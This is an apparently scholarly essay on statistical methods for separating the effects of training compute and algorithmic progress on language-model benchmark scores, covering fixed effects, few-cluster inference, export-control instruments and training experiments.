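The most thorough application of fixed effects to language models is the study by Mertens and colleagues, which covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard for open models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The regression is

$$\text{log-odds}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10}C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

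The score is on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for random guessing. The period effect δ covers progress that all developers share in each of three periods, the first ending in September 2023 and the last starting in July 2024. The developer effect ν covers consistent differences in efficiency between developers, which the paper calls "secret sauce". Ten major developers have their own constants, and the rest are in three groups by the average compute of their models. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

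The estimated return to compute is 0.789 and the last period's effect is 0.692, so matching a last-period score in the first period would have taken 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much compute. This gain was already present by the middle period, whose effect was 0.702.

Mertens and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for. Compute accounts for 32% in the full sample and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. The unexplained shares are 47% and 36%. Across the samples they tried, shared progress accounts for 3 to 10%. Developer effects account for 14 to 34% according to the results section, but the introduction gives 14 to 18%.

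These shares depend on how widely compute varied across the sample as well as on the return to compute, so a forecaster needs the return itself rather than the share. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. If that spread had been half as wide on a logarithmic scale, the same return would have produced only a quarter as much variance.

### The 80 to 90% at the frontier

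The paper's main result is that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The exact shares were 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best model of the last.

Both percentages depend on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce them if the count starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP but give 62% and 84% if it starts at 10²¹ FLOP, and neither starting point is more correct.

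The change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem. Of the 2.5 rise in log-odds, compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta 0.3, while the model-specific part fell by 1.3. It fell because Llama 2 70B did better than the regression predicts and GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts from its recorded compute, which may be too high.

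Efficiency matters more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the lowest compute used to score 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The regression attributes this reduction about equally to shared progress and developer effects. With small developers included, the fall is about 8,000-fold. Like other estimates based on the lowest-compute model to reach a threshold, these figures are biased toward models whose recorded compute is too low.

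### How different are the developers?

Mertens and colleagues report that some developers use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. The comparison is between the best developer and the group of small developers, many of them non-profit. Among the ten major ones, the largest gap is about 27-fold, between Nvidia and DeepSeek. (This figure and the conversions below come from the paper's coefficients, using the same calculation as for shared progress.)

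The leading closed labs are in between. The estimates put Anthropic at roughly 9 times the efficiency of the small developers, OpenAI at 10 times and xAI at 13 times. None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from no advantage, and the 95% interval for OpenAI runs from about 0.2 to over 500 times. The panel therefore provides very little information about the labs whose algorithms matter most to a forecast of the frontier.

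Developer effects can also include the uncounted compute of teacher models, which Mertens and colleagues list among the possible sources of a developer's advantage.

Models from the same developer also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After adjustment for period and developer, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap is 186-fold. Some of this variation probably reflects real experimentation, but it also includes errors in the compute figures and differences in fine-tuning.

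The paper traces 770 of the leaderboard's models to 211 base models. For a fine-tuned model, the panel normally uses its base model's training token count. Several versions of one base model therefore have almost the same recorded compute but different scores. The differences in score count as differences in compute efficiency, although the versions share a pre-training run. The 809 rows also provide far fewer than 809 independent pieces of evidence about the return to compute.

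### What pooling hides

The main regression uses a single return to compute and a single path of shared progress for all developers. An appendix gives separate, widely differing results for the major developers and for the smaller and larger halves of their models. Standard errors in the table are in brackets. The saving of 7.5 is the paper's figure, while the other three savings and the yearly rates are calculated from its coefficients. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart.

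| Sample | Models | Return to tenfold compute | Effect of the last period | Saving from shared progress | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51× | 11× |

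For the larger models, the period effect is only slightly higher than in the full sample, but dividing it by a much lower return raises the estimated saving from 7.5-fold to 51-fold. The estimates are also very uncertain. Varying the period effect by two standard errors in either direction, with the return held fixed, gives a range of about 4-fold to 700-fold for the larger models. For the smaller models, the range runs from a fourfold loss of efficiency to a 12-fold gain, so the two ranges overlap.

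The difference in returns is harder to dismiss, at 0.63 with a standard error of about 0.27. Splitting models by compute doesn't bias the slope if the formula is right, so the difference suggests that the true relation flattens at high compute or that outsiders overestimated the compute of the largest models. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the return changed over time and found no significant change, but their test allows the return to differ between periods, not between small and large models.

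The explanation of progress at the frontier depends on the choice of coefficients. The next table uses the larger models' coefficients for the same pair of models.

| Source of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Coefficients from all developers | Coefficients from larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Shared progress | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Difference between the labs | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Specific to the two models | −1.3 | −0.7 |
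| Total (rounded) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Compute now accounts for about two-thirds of the rise instead of more than 100%. With the lower figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and the same coefficient, compute would account for about half.

Forecasts also depend on whether the return to compute is estimated from smaller or larger models. Starting from a score of 50%, ten times more compute raises the score to 75% with the estimate for smaller models but only to 61% with the estimate for larger ones. If compute stayed fixed for two years and shared progress continued at its average rate, the score would be 58% with the estimates for smaller models and 73% with those for larger ones. A forecast about frontier models should probably rely more on the larger models, even though the full-sample estimate uses 13 times as many rows.

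### Giving each lab its own slope

Fixed effects let labs start from different levels but assume that all of them gain equally from extra compute. Ruan and colleagues made a similar assumption when they treated model families as differing only in efficiency. This assumption may be wrong. Mundlak came to think that firms choose their technology together with their inputs, so a firm planning large-scale production may use a different method. A lab planning a very large training run might likewise choose a different architecture.

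Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels*, write this as

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i x_{it} + u_{it}, \qquad \beta_i = \beta_0 + \eta_i$$

Lab i has its own constant α and its own return to compute β, which differs from the average return β₀ by η. The fixed-effects estimate of β₀ is a weighted average of the labs' slopes, with more weight on labs whose compute varies more. If those labs also gain more from compute, the estimate is too high.

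Suppose one lab has a return to compute of 1.0 and another has 0.5. Each has released the same number of models, but the standard deviation of log compute is twice as large at the first lab. The pooled estimate weights each lab's slope by the variance of its log compute, so the first lab's slope counts four times as much and the estimate is 0.9, though the true average is 0.75. It is plausible that compute varies more at labs with higher returns, because they have more reason to scale up.

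The mean-group estimator avoids the problem by fitting a separate regression for each lab and taking the simple average of the slopes. Pesaran and Yang's rule of thumb is that this needs at least 2k + 1 models from every lab, where k is the number of coefficients. If each lab has a constant, a return to compute and a date trend, that means at least seven models per lab. Even with that many models, their theory relies on a large number of labs, and there are only about ten major ones.

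Slopes estimated separately for each lab also tend to look more different than they are. In *Heterogeneity in Panel Data*, Mairesse and Griliches fitted production functions for about 1,750 manufacturing firms in France, the United States and Japan. The slopes varied widely, and they mainly asked how much of the variation was real and how much was sampling noise. Suppose ten labs' estimated returns have a standard deviation of 0.36 and a typical standard error of 0.30. Subtracting the variance due to noise leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.2.

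Partial pooling uses this information to improve each lab's estimate. It moves the lab's own slope towards the average of all labs, and moves it further when the slope is less precise:

$$\tilde r_{\text{lab}} = w\,\hat r_{\text{lab}} + (1-w)\,\bar r, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Here τ is the true standard deviation between labs and SE is the standard error of the lab's own slope. If τ is 0.2, the average return is 0.8, and a lab's slope is 1.4 with a standard error of 0.3, then w is 0.31 and the adjusted return is 0.98. With a standard error of 0.1, the adjusted return would be 1.28.

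Partial pooling usually assumes that labs' returns to compute come from a common normal distribution and are unrelated to how much compute the labs use. This assumption matters most for labs with few models, because their estimates depend mainly on the average across labs. If the leading closed labs gain more from compute than the open developers that make up most of the panel, partial pooling will bias the closed labs' estimates downward. With ten labs, it is also hard to estimate τ, the standard deviation of returns across labs.

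Random effects apply the same idea to the labs' constants. The analyst assumes that the constants come from a common distribution and are unrelated to compute, rather than estimating each one freely. The estimate is more precise because it uses differences between labs as well as within them. But if better labs buy more compute, the bias comes back. In the example of two labs and four models, random effects would give a return between the correct 0.8 and the pooled 1.1.

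A random-effects model assumes that a lab's advantage is unrelated to how much compute it uses, which is doubtful and can bias the estimated effect of compute. A 1978 result by Mundlak implies that letting the advantage depend on the lab's average compute removes this bias, but also makes the estimate identical to the fixed-effects one. The random-effects estimate was therefore more precise only because of the doubtful assumption.

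Random effects and partial pooling are still useful for forecasting a lab that isn't in the panel. Arellano points out that individual constants help forecast the same units but not others. Random effects and partial pooling model how labs vary, so they at least provide an expected value and a range for a new lab.

### Uncertainty with about ten labs

Models from one lab share staff, data and code, so their errors tend to be alike. The usual remedy is clustered standard errors, which allow any pattern of correlation within a lab but assume that different labs are independent. Suppose each of ten labs has 12 models and the relevant correlation between them is 0.2. A standard formula for clusters of equal size multiplies the variance by

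$$1 + (12-1)\times 0.2 = 3.2$$

so the true standard error is about 1.8 times the one that treats models as independent.

Adding a constant for each lab usually doesn't remove the correlation between models from the same lab. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the constant removes it only if whatever the observations share affects them all equally. If a new data team improves a lab's later models more than its earlier ones, for example, some correlation remains.

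Clustered standard errors work well with many clusters but tend to be too small with few, sometimes much too small. Mertens and colleagues cluster by developer, and they have only seven developers in the sample of smaller models and ten in the sample of larger ones. A common adjustment is to use a t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. With this adjustment, the 95% intervals for the return are 0.51 to 1.68 for the smaller models and 0.20 to 0.73 for the larger ones. The intervals overlap, so the evidence that returns differ is suggestive but not strong.

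The standard errors of the developer effects are even less reliable. In the full sample, Nvidia's standard error is 0.070, which looks very precise. But Nvidia's constant is estimated only from Nvidia's models, and including it forces their residuals to average zero. The clustered formula estimates uncertainty from each lab's combined residuals, so it misses most of the uncertainty in that constant. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that inference is extremely unreliable in the equivalent case, where only one cluster receives a treatment.

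Choosing the clusters is also difficult. If several developers fine-tuned the same base model, the errors for their models are related even though the models are in different clusters. Grouping models by the origin of their base model would account for this but leave fewer clusters. When there are few clusters, MacKinnon and colleagues consider it safer to use the level of clustering that gives the largest standard error than to always use the broadest level.

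A simple check is to leave out one lab at a time and estimate the return again. The results also give a standard error, known as the cluster jackknife:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\hat r_{(-g)} - \hat r\big)^2$$

G is the number of labs, and r̂₍₋g₎ is the estimate without lab g. If leaving out any of ten labs moves the estimate by 0.03, the standard error is 0.09. If leaving out one of them moves it by 0.3 instead, the standard error rises to 0.30. Publishing the ten estimates would show readers whether a result depends on a single company.

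MacKinnon and colleagues recommend that analysts usually also report a wild cluster bootstrap, which tests a particular value of the return, such as zero.

1. Fit the regression with the return fixed at that value, and calculate the residuals.
2. For each lab, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its residuals. Add the residuals back to the fitted values to create an artificial set of results.
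3. Estimate the return from the artificial results, and divide its distance from the tested value by its standard error.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the artificial ratio is at least as large as the real one.

Reversing the signs of all a lab's residuals together preserves any correlation among them. Ten labs allow 1,024 combinations of signs, which is enough for a reasonable test. Five labs allow only 32, and reversing every sign in a combination gives a ratio of the same size, so the p-value can't fall below about 6%.

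The bootstrap doesn't fully solve the problem of having few labs. *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that with few clusters (here, labs), the bootstrap's known guarantees require the explanatory variables to have fairly similar distributions in every cluster. Labs don't meet this condition if one trains only small models while another trains models of every size. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that a common version of the bootstrap also fails on some data with very heavy tails, where a few extreme clusters can dominate the result.

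### When past capability is in the regression

A lab's next model usually builds on its last one, so it seems natural to include the earlier model's capability in the regression:

$$y_{it} = \rho\,y_{i,t-1} + r\,x_{it} + a_i + \text{error}$$

Here y is the log-odds of a score, x is log compute, and ρ is the part of the previous model's capability that carries over. A permanent tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by r in the first model and eventually by r/(1 − ρ). If r is 0.4 and ρ is 0.5, these increases are 0.4 and 0.8.

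Fitting a constant for each lab biases the estimate of ρ in a short panel. Fitting the constant amounts to subtracting the lab's average from each of its results. That average includes the errors of all its models, and the earlier capability on the right-hand side includes some of the same errors. The two sides of the equation therefore become correlated for reasons unrelated to progress. Economists call this Nickell bias, after Stephen Nickell, who worked out its size in 1981.

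In the simplest case, without compute in the regression, a true ρ of 0.5 would be estimated at about 0.17 with five observations per lab and 0.34 with ten. If r were still estimated correctly at 0.4, the estimated total effect of compute would be 0.48 or 0.61 instead of 0.8. Adding more labs would not help, because the same bias would affect each new lab's data.

More models per lab would reduce this error, but including them usually means covering more years, and a lab's advantage is less likely to stay constant over a longer period. Pooling also causes problems when labs get different returns to compute. Pesaran and Yang note that when a regression includes past results as an explanatory variable, differences in slope between labs are automatically correlated with the explanatory variables, so the fixed-effects estimate can remain wrong however long the panel is.

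Leaving past capability out of the regression isn't necessarily safer. Pluemper and Troeger's *Not so harmless after all* shows that when a regression misdescribes how the past affects the present, fixed effects can amplify the resulting bias, and can even make the estimates worse than they would be without fixed effects. If capability does carry over from one model to the next, a regression that ignores it may attribute the benefits of earlier models to current compute. An analyst with ten labs and a handful of models from each can report results with and without past capability, but probably can't tell from the panel alone which are closer to the truth.

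## Instruments, proxies for quality, and experiments

Fixed effects give the wrong answer when a lab's algorithms improve just before it scales up. To handle this, an analyst needs information from outside the usual panel, such as an event that changed how much compute a lab could get, a record of the lab's other decisions, or training runs in which a researcher set the compute.

### How an instrument works

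An instrument is a factor that shifts compute and affects results only through compute. Suppose a chip supplier can't fill all its orders and draws lots to decide which labs have to wait. The losers train their next models on schedule but with fewer chips. On average, their log₁₀ C is 0.5 lower than the winners', roughly a threefold difference in compute, and their log-odds are 0.4 lower. The return to compute is then

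$$\hat r = \frac{\text{difference in log-odds}}{\text{difference in }\log_{10}C} = \frac{-0.4}{-0.5} = 0.8$$

Labs with good algorithms were as likely to lose as any others, so their better algorithms don't distort the comparison.

An instrument must change compute and have no other connection to results. The analyst can check the first condition in the data, but nobody can fully check the second. *IV-ICL* (2026), a paper on estimating causal effects with instruments, splits the second condition into two parts. The instrument must be unrelated to hidden causes of the outcome once the analyst has allowed for the recorded ones, and it must not affect the outcome directly.

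A lottery guarantees only that hidden causes are unrelated to the instrument. The losing labs might respond to the shortage by making their training code more efficient, which is a direct effect. In general,

$$\hat r = r + \frac{d}{\pi}$$

where π is the instrument's effect on log₁₀ C and d is its effect on log-odds by any other route. If the efficiency work adds 0.1 to the losers' log-odds, the estimate falls to 0.8 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.6. If losing the lottery had reduced log compute by only 0.1, the same efficiency work would produce an estimate of −0.2. An instrument that barely moves compute therefore turns a small violation into a large error.

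Even a good instrument may not measure the effect that a forecast needs. A lab that is short of chips also runs fewer experiments, so its algorithms may be worse. This violates the second condition if the goal is to estimate the direct effect of compute, but it is part of the total effect. A comparison between labs still misses the part of the total effect that comes from discoveries that spread to all of them. The estimate also applies only to labs whose compute the instrument changed, which may not be the labs in the forecast.

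### Chip export controls

Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument that changes labs' compute without changing their algorithms, but doesn't name one. No published study appears to have used an instrument for training compute.

United States export controls are the obvious candidate for an instrument. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting sales of high-performance AI chips to China. The controls seem to limit supply. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, compared the published plans and estimated production of Nvidia and its Chinese rival Huawei and concluded that Huawei is falling further behind. But the effect on any one lab is hard to measure. *The H20 Problem*, from IFP, a think tank that thinks the controls let too much through, reports that Huawei stockpiled restricted components before the rules took effect. It also judges that the supercomputer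 DeepSeek used to train its V3 model probably breached the controls.

The controls fail the second condition more clearly, because they changed algorithms too. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted by building compute-efficient models and improving their software. Suppose the controls cut a lab's compute to about a third of what it would have been, and its extra efficiency work added 0.2 to its log-odds. The estimated return to compute would then be 0.4 instead of the true 0.8.

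The kind of compute changed as well as the amount. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the unrestricted chips except for slower data transfer and, in the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s. FLOP counts don't reflect these differences, even though slow connections between chips can affect which model designs are practical.

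Later rounds of controls have a further problem because they responded to Chinese labs' results. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* reports that the Commerce Department restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in response to the model DeepSeek released in January 2025, which was much better than many people had expected. If good results lead to tighter controls, a regression may show restricted labs doing well, which would make compute seem to matter little. The October 2022 rule is less exposed to this problem because it came before these results.

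A chip shortage may also reduce labs' revenue and the data they get from users, both of which influence later models. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* expects additional Nvidia chips to help Chinese companies serve users abroad. Export controls may also affect the data in the panel. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls gave Chinese supercomputer owners a reason to be more secretive, although its database continued to cover 10 to 20% of China's computing performance.

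The closest study to an instrumental-variables analysis is a conference paper, *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*. Its abstract reports that AI benchmark results improved after successive restrictions on Nvidia chips, and it proposes tests of how developers adapted. Using the restrictions as an instrument while ignoring everything else that changed would produce a negative estimate of the return to compute. The general upward trend and developers' adaptation are much more likely explanations for the gains.

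Comparing Chinese labs with others before and after an export-control rule would remove any trend they share. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses this method, called difference-in-differences, to study how the controls affected firms' finances. For AI labs, it would estimate the effect of the policy, including any adaptation to it, rather than the return to compute. The 2022 rule also affected every Chinese lab at once, so an analyst couldn't separate its effect from the effects of other changes in China at about the same time.

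### Delivery delays and power shortages

Smaller, more local shocks might work better. The table shows how each candidate could affect results other than by changing the amount of compute. The entries for delays and power shortages are conjectures, since nobody seems to have tested either as an instrument.

| Candidate | Algorithms | Staffing | Release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Labs put more effort into efficiency | Labs may hire more software engineers | Labs may wait for permitted chips |
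| Delivery delays | Researchers have longer to test methods on small models | Little change in the short run | Labs may postpone a run until the chips arrive |
| Power shortages | Labs may cut experiments to protect the main run | Little change unless the shortage lasts | Labs may postpone a run or move it elsewhere |

Release dates matter because algorithms improve over time. In the worked example, a six-month delay adds 0.15 to the log-odds. If a lab waits for its chips and then uses all of them, the delay changes the model's release date but not its compute, so the delay isn't an instrument for compute.

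Suppliers also rarely decide at random which customers to serve first. A chip maker may favor its largest or most promising customers, in which case labs with better algorithms wait less. Power shortages have a similar weakness, because well-run labs may secure electricity years ahead or choose sites with plenty of it. An unexpected failure at a factory or substation would provide more convincing evidence, especially if it affected some labs but not others that had made the same plans.

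Such an event would affect few models. If it delayed 10 of 20 models and reduced their log compute by 0.5, and the results had an error of 0.4, the standard error of the estimated return would be about 0.36. An estimate of 0.8 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.5, too wide to distinguish between the two models in the earlier forecast of a slowdown.

### An instrument for research, not training

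Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an instrument on a panel of AI labs to study how easily labs can replace compute with researchers when looking for better algorithms. The answer matters to forecasts in which AI systems do much of the research, but it is not a direct estimate of how much a model improves when a lab trains it with more compute.

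Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a lab always buys the cheapest mix of research compute K and staff H, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{W}{P}$$

where W is the wage and P is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive and wages stay the same. With σ = 0, the lab keeps the same amount of compute per researcher. With σ = 1, it doubles it. Above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, so that a shortage of either holds back research.

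In a second version of the model, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The relevant quantity is then the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This adds the term (1 − σ) ln K_train to the equation. Compute has become cheaper, but training runs have grown so fast that each near-frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to wages.

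The panel covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The regressions use 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the years listed for the four labs add up to only 25. Both versions include a constant for each lab. The table shows the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Estimate | Compute and researchers | Near-frontier experiments and researchers |
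|---|---|---|
| Main | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The two versions give opposite answers. In the first, halving the price of compute leads a lab to use about six times as much of it per researcher. In the second, σ is close to zero, so extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the answer.

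Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimate how strongly algorithms respond to research effort. Several of their central estimates are high enough for AI researchers to set off self-accelerating progress. But if σ is 1, the lack of extra compute reduces those estimates by about two-thirds, and all of them fall below the level needed for this.

### Does the wage instrument help?

Wages and compute per researcher may rise together for reasons other than substitution. If a new tool makes researchers more productive, for example, labs may pay them more and give them more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore use the local wage for skilled workers as an instrument for the ratio of wages to compute prices. They argue that local wages affect what a lab pays but don't quickly affect how a global AI company does research.

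The results barely change, as the last row of the table shows. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts the price ratio, is 125 in the compute version and 9.9 in the experiments version. By a common rule of thumb, it should be at least 10.

The F-statistic could be high just because the instrument and the price ratio both have trends. The regressions have no separate constant for each year, and local wages, compute prices and compute per researcher have all followed long trends. An instrument that shares the trend of the variable it replaces will tend to reproduce the original estimate, including any bias. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, so there are at most three separate local wage histories. An AI boom may also push up wages in cities with large labs.

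Local wages wouldn't work as an instrument for training compute either. Higher wages may lead a lab to hire fewer researchers, which would affect its algorithms as well as its compute.

### Objections to the estimates

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab and year. They acknowledge that their experiments version therefore assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation. Only the relationship between staff numbers and relative prices is left to identify σ.

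A reader of an earlier version pointed out that the method implied research compute worth only about $30 million at OpenAI, which spent about $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill replied that the shortfall doesn't bias σ if it is unrelated to the ratio of wages to compute prices. That is true, but the shortfall and the ratio have probably both changed a lot over the decade.

Another reader doubted that labs pay market prices or choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff. Cloud companies that invest in a lab may also supply its compute, employees receive much of their pay in shares, and a fast-growing lab may find it harder to train and manage new staff than to pay them. The reader's rough guess was that Anthropic's spending on compute relative to staff was about nine times what the theory predicts. Whitfill accepted that such difficulties could bias σ and suggested controlling for a lab's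 earlier staff numbers.

The objection with the largest effect concerned the price of compute. Better algorithms let researchers do more with each operation, so the effective price of compute falls faster than the price of hardware. Adjusting for this, assuming algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, lowers σ in the compute version from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar in every robustness test, but 0.89 is below 1, so compute and researchers are no longer clearly substitutes. The adjustment doesn't affect the experiments version, because better algorithms increase effective research and training compute by the same proportion.

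The eight-month figure comes from the 2024 panel study of algorithmic progress, so any selection bias in that study also affects the new estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings on substitution as inconclusive.

### Using a lab's decisions to infer its algorithms

If a lab knows how good its algorithms are, its decisions may reveal their quality. Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes turned this idea into a method in a 1996 study of American telecommunications equipment makers. They assumed that among firms with the same capital, more productive ones invest more, so an analyst who sees a firm's investment and capital can infer its productivity. Economists call this a control function approach.

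James Levinsohn and Amil Petrin changed the method in 2003 to use materials and energy instead of investment. Many plants invest nothing in a given year, so investment doesn't show any differences in their productivity, but nearly all of them buy materials and energy.

Daniel Ackerberg, Kevin Caves and Garth Frazer found a flaw in both methods, which they corrected in 2015. Both estimated the effect of labour in an initial regression that controlled for capital and the revealing decision. But if a firm hires workers using the same information, those two variables already determine how many it hires, leaving no independent variation in labour from which to estimate its effect. They instead used the initial regression only to remove noise and estimated the effects of all inputs afterwards.

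For an AI lab, let x be log training compute, q the contribution of algorithms to the log-odds, and m a decision such as how much to spend on experiments. The corrected method assumes that m depends only on q and x and rises with q. It then takes four steps.

1. Regress the log-odds on a flexible function of m and x. The fitted value, Φ, equals rx + q, without the luck of a particular training run or test.
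2. Choose a trial value of r and calculate q = Φ − rx for every model.
3. Predict each model's q from that of the lab's previous model. The remainder is the unexpected change in quality.
4. Try other values of r until the unexpected changes are unrelated to compute that labs had committed to beforehand.

Suppose labs A and B each trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and Φ was 0.6 for A and 0 for B. Lab A had already ordered enough chips to train its next model with 10²⁵ FLOP, while B planned no increase. Both labs' algorithms then improved by 0.1, so Φ rose to 1.5 at A and 0.1 at B. With a trial return of 1.1, A's algorithms would appear to have worsened by 0.2. With a trial return of 0.5, they would appear to have improved by 0.4. Only a return of 0.8 gives both labs the same improvement of 0.1.

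Unlike fixed effects, this method can still work if a lab's algorithms improve between models or a lucky release helps pay for more compute.

### Why AI labs strain the method

Researchers can infer quality from investment only if nothing else unrecorded influences investment. At an AI lab, investment also depends on funding, the supply of chips and competitors' plans. A lab that raises money because investors are enthusiastic about AI may spend more on experiments, and a researcher using this method would wrongly conclude that its algorithms had improved.

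Suppose the true return is 0.5 and confounding raises the estimate to 0.8. Suppose also that algorithm quality accounts for only half of the variation in m that compute doesn't explain, and that funding unrelated to training compute accounts for the rest. Controlling for m in a simple linear regression then removes half the bias, which lowers the estimate to 0.65. In practice, funding probably raises training compute too. The estimate could then fall below 0.5, because the regression would attribute part of compute's own effect to m.

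Better algorithms may also lead to less investment, as in Whitfill's example of a lab that stops scaling up once it is ahead. If labs with mediocre and excellent algorithms both spend little, the analyst can't use spending to tell them apart. Competition makes this worse, because a lab's best response to a rival depends on how good the rival's algorithms are. Letting the relation between m and q differ by period would account for conditions common to all labs, but not for each lab's particular position.

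The fourth step also requires that the lab set its compute before its algorithms changed. Labs order chips long in advance, but they can move chips between projects much faster. An analyst can instead use the compute of the lab's previous model, which helps only if it predicts the current model's compute well.

Finally, the data barely exist. Electricity use works as a proxy in studies of factories, but at an AI lab it would mostly measure compute, not the quality of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute labs spend running AI systems for their own research, and they want labs to publish how much they use for this and for experiments. Even complete records would cover only about ten major labs, whereas economists usually apply these methods to hundreds or thousands of firms.

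### Controlled training experiments

Training experiments avoid confounding by labs' budget decisions, because the researcher sets the compute. Researchers measure the return to compute by training models of several sizes with one recipe and fitting a line to the results. They measure algorithmic progress by training models with an old method and a new one, at several scales and on the same data, and comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same result.

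The results may not apply to larger models. König and colleagues call this a threat to external validity and point out that small experiments can't reveal whether it is serious. Finding out requires training a large model. Extrapolation sometimes works well, though. For example, DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

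Extrapolating to other training recipes has worked less well. König and colleagues cite several studies in which scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, and another in which small models were no longer reliable for choosing data once other training settings changed. Most scaling laws predict loss, which changes smoothly with scale. Predictions of benchmark scores have had mixed results, and an ability that appears only in large models can't be studied in small ones.

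The size of the risk depends on how far the estimate has to stretch. Suppose a new method saves threefold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the saving grows in proportion to compute raised to the power δ. At 10²³ FLOP, the saving is

$$3\times(10^5)^{\delta}$$

The saving is still threefold if δ is zero and about 9.5-fold if δ is 0.1, but it disappears if δ is −0.1. The experiments with retrained LSTMs and transformers have this problem, since most of their estimated saving at the frontier comes from extrapolation.

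Analysts can still use an experimental estimate of the return to compute to correct results from a panel. They use it to calculate compute's contribution to each model's result, subtract that contribution, and regress what remains on the date, much as Ho and colleagues did with their LLaMA slopes. In the worked example, an experimental return of 0.6 would give a yearly algorithmic gain of 0.78 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.42. The regression is needed because the date coefficient has to be re-estimated too, for the same reason that undermined Whitfill's ninefold figure.

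The analyst can also combine the two sources. Suppose the experimental return of 0.6 could be off by about 0.2 because of extrapolation, and the panel's 0.8 could be off by about 0.3 because of selection. If the two errors are independent, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives 0.66, with an error of about 0.17. This result depends on the analyst's judgement of both errors, but a decision to ignore either source also depends on that judgement.

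### Experiments on research itself

Training experiments measure the direct effect of compute. To measure its effect on the discovery of better algorithms, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. They don't expect experiments to solve everything, partly because testing whether a discovery works at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

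Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomize both staff and compute across teams. If doubling both helps much more than one would expect from the gains of doubling each alone, the two are complements. Since this would be expensive, they also propose using AI systems in place of the extra staff, or surveying managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap, but managers' guesses about situations they have never faced could be badly wrong.

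Even a well-run trial would understate what the extra compute achieved if teams adopted one another's discoveries, as comparisons between labs do.

### When the experiment randomizes users

Ali Merali of Yale University has run large randomized trials of AI models with professional workers. In one, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising financial reports and evaluating contracts. Each worked without AI or with a randomly assigned model, with models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Each year of frontier progress reduced task time by about 8%. Merali attributed 56% of this reduction to training compute and 44% to better algorithms.

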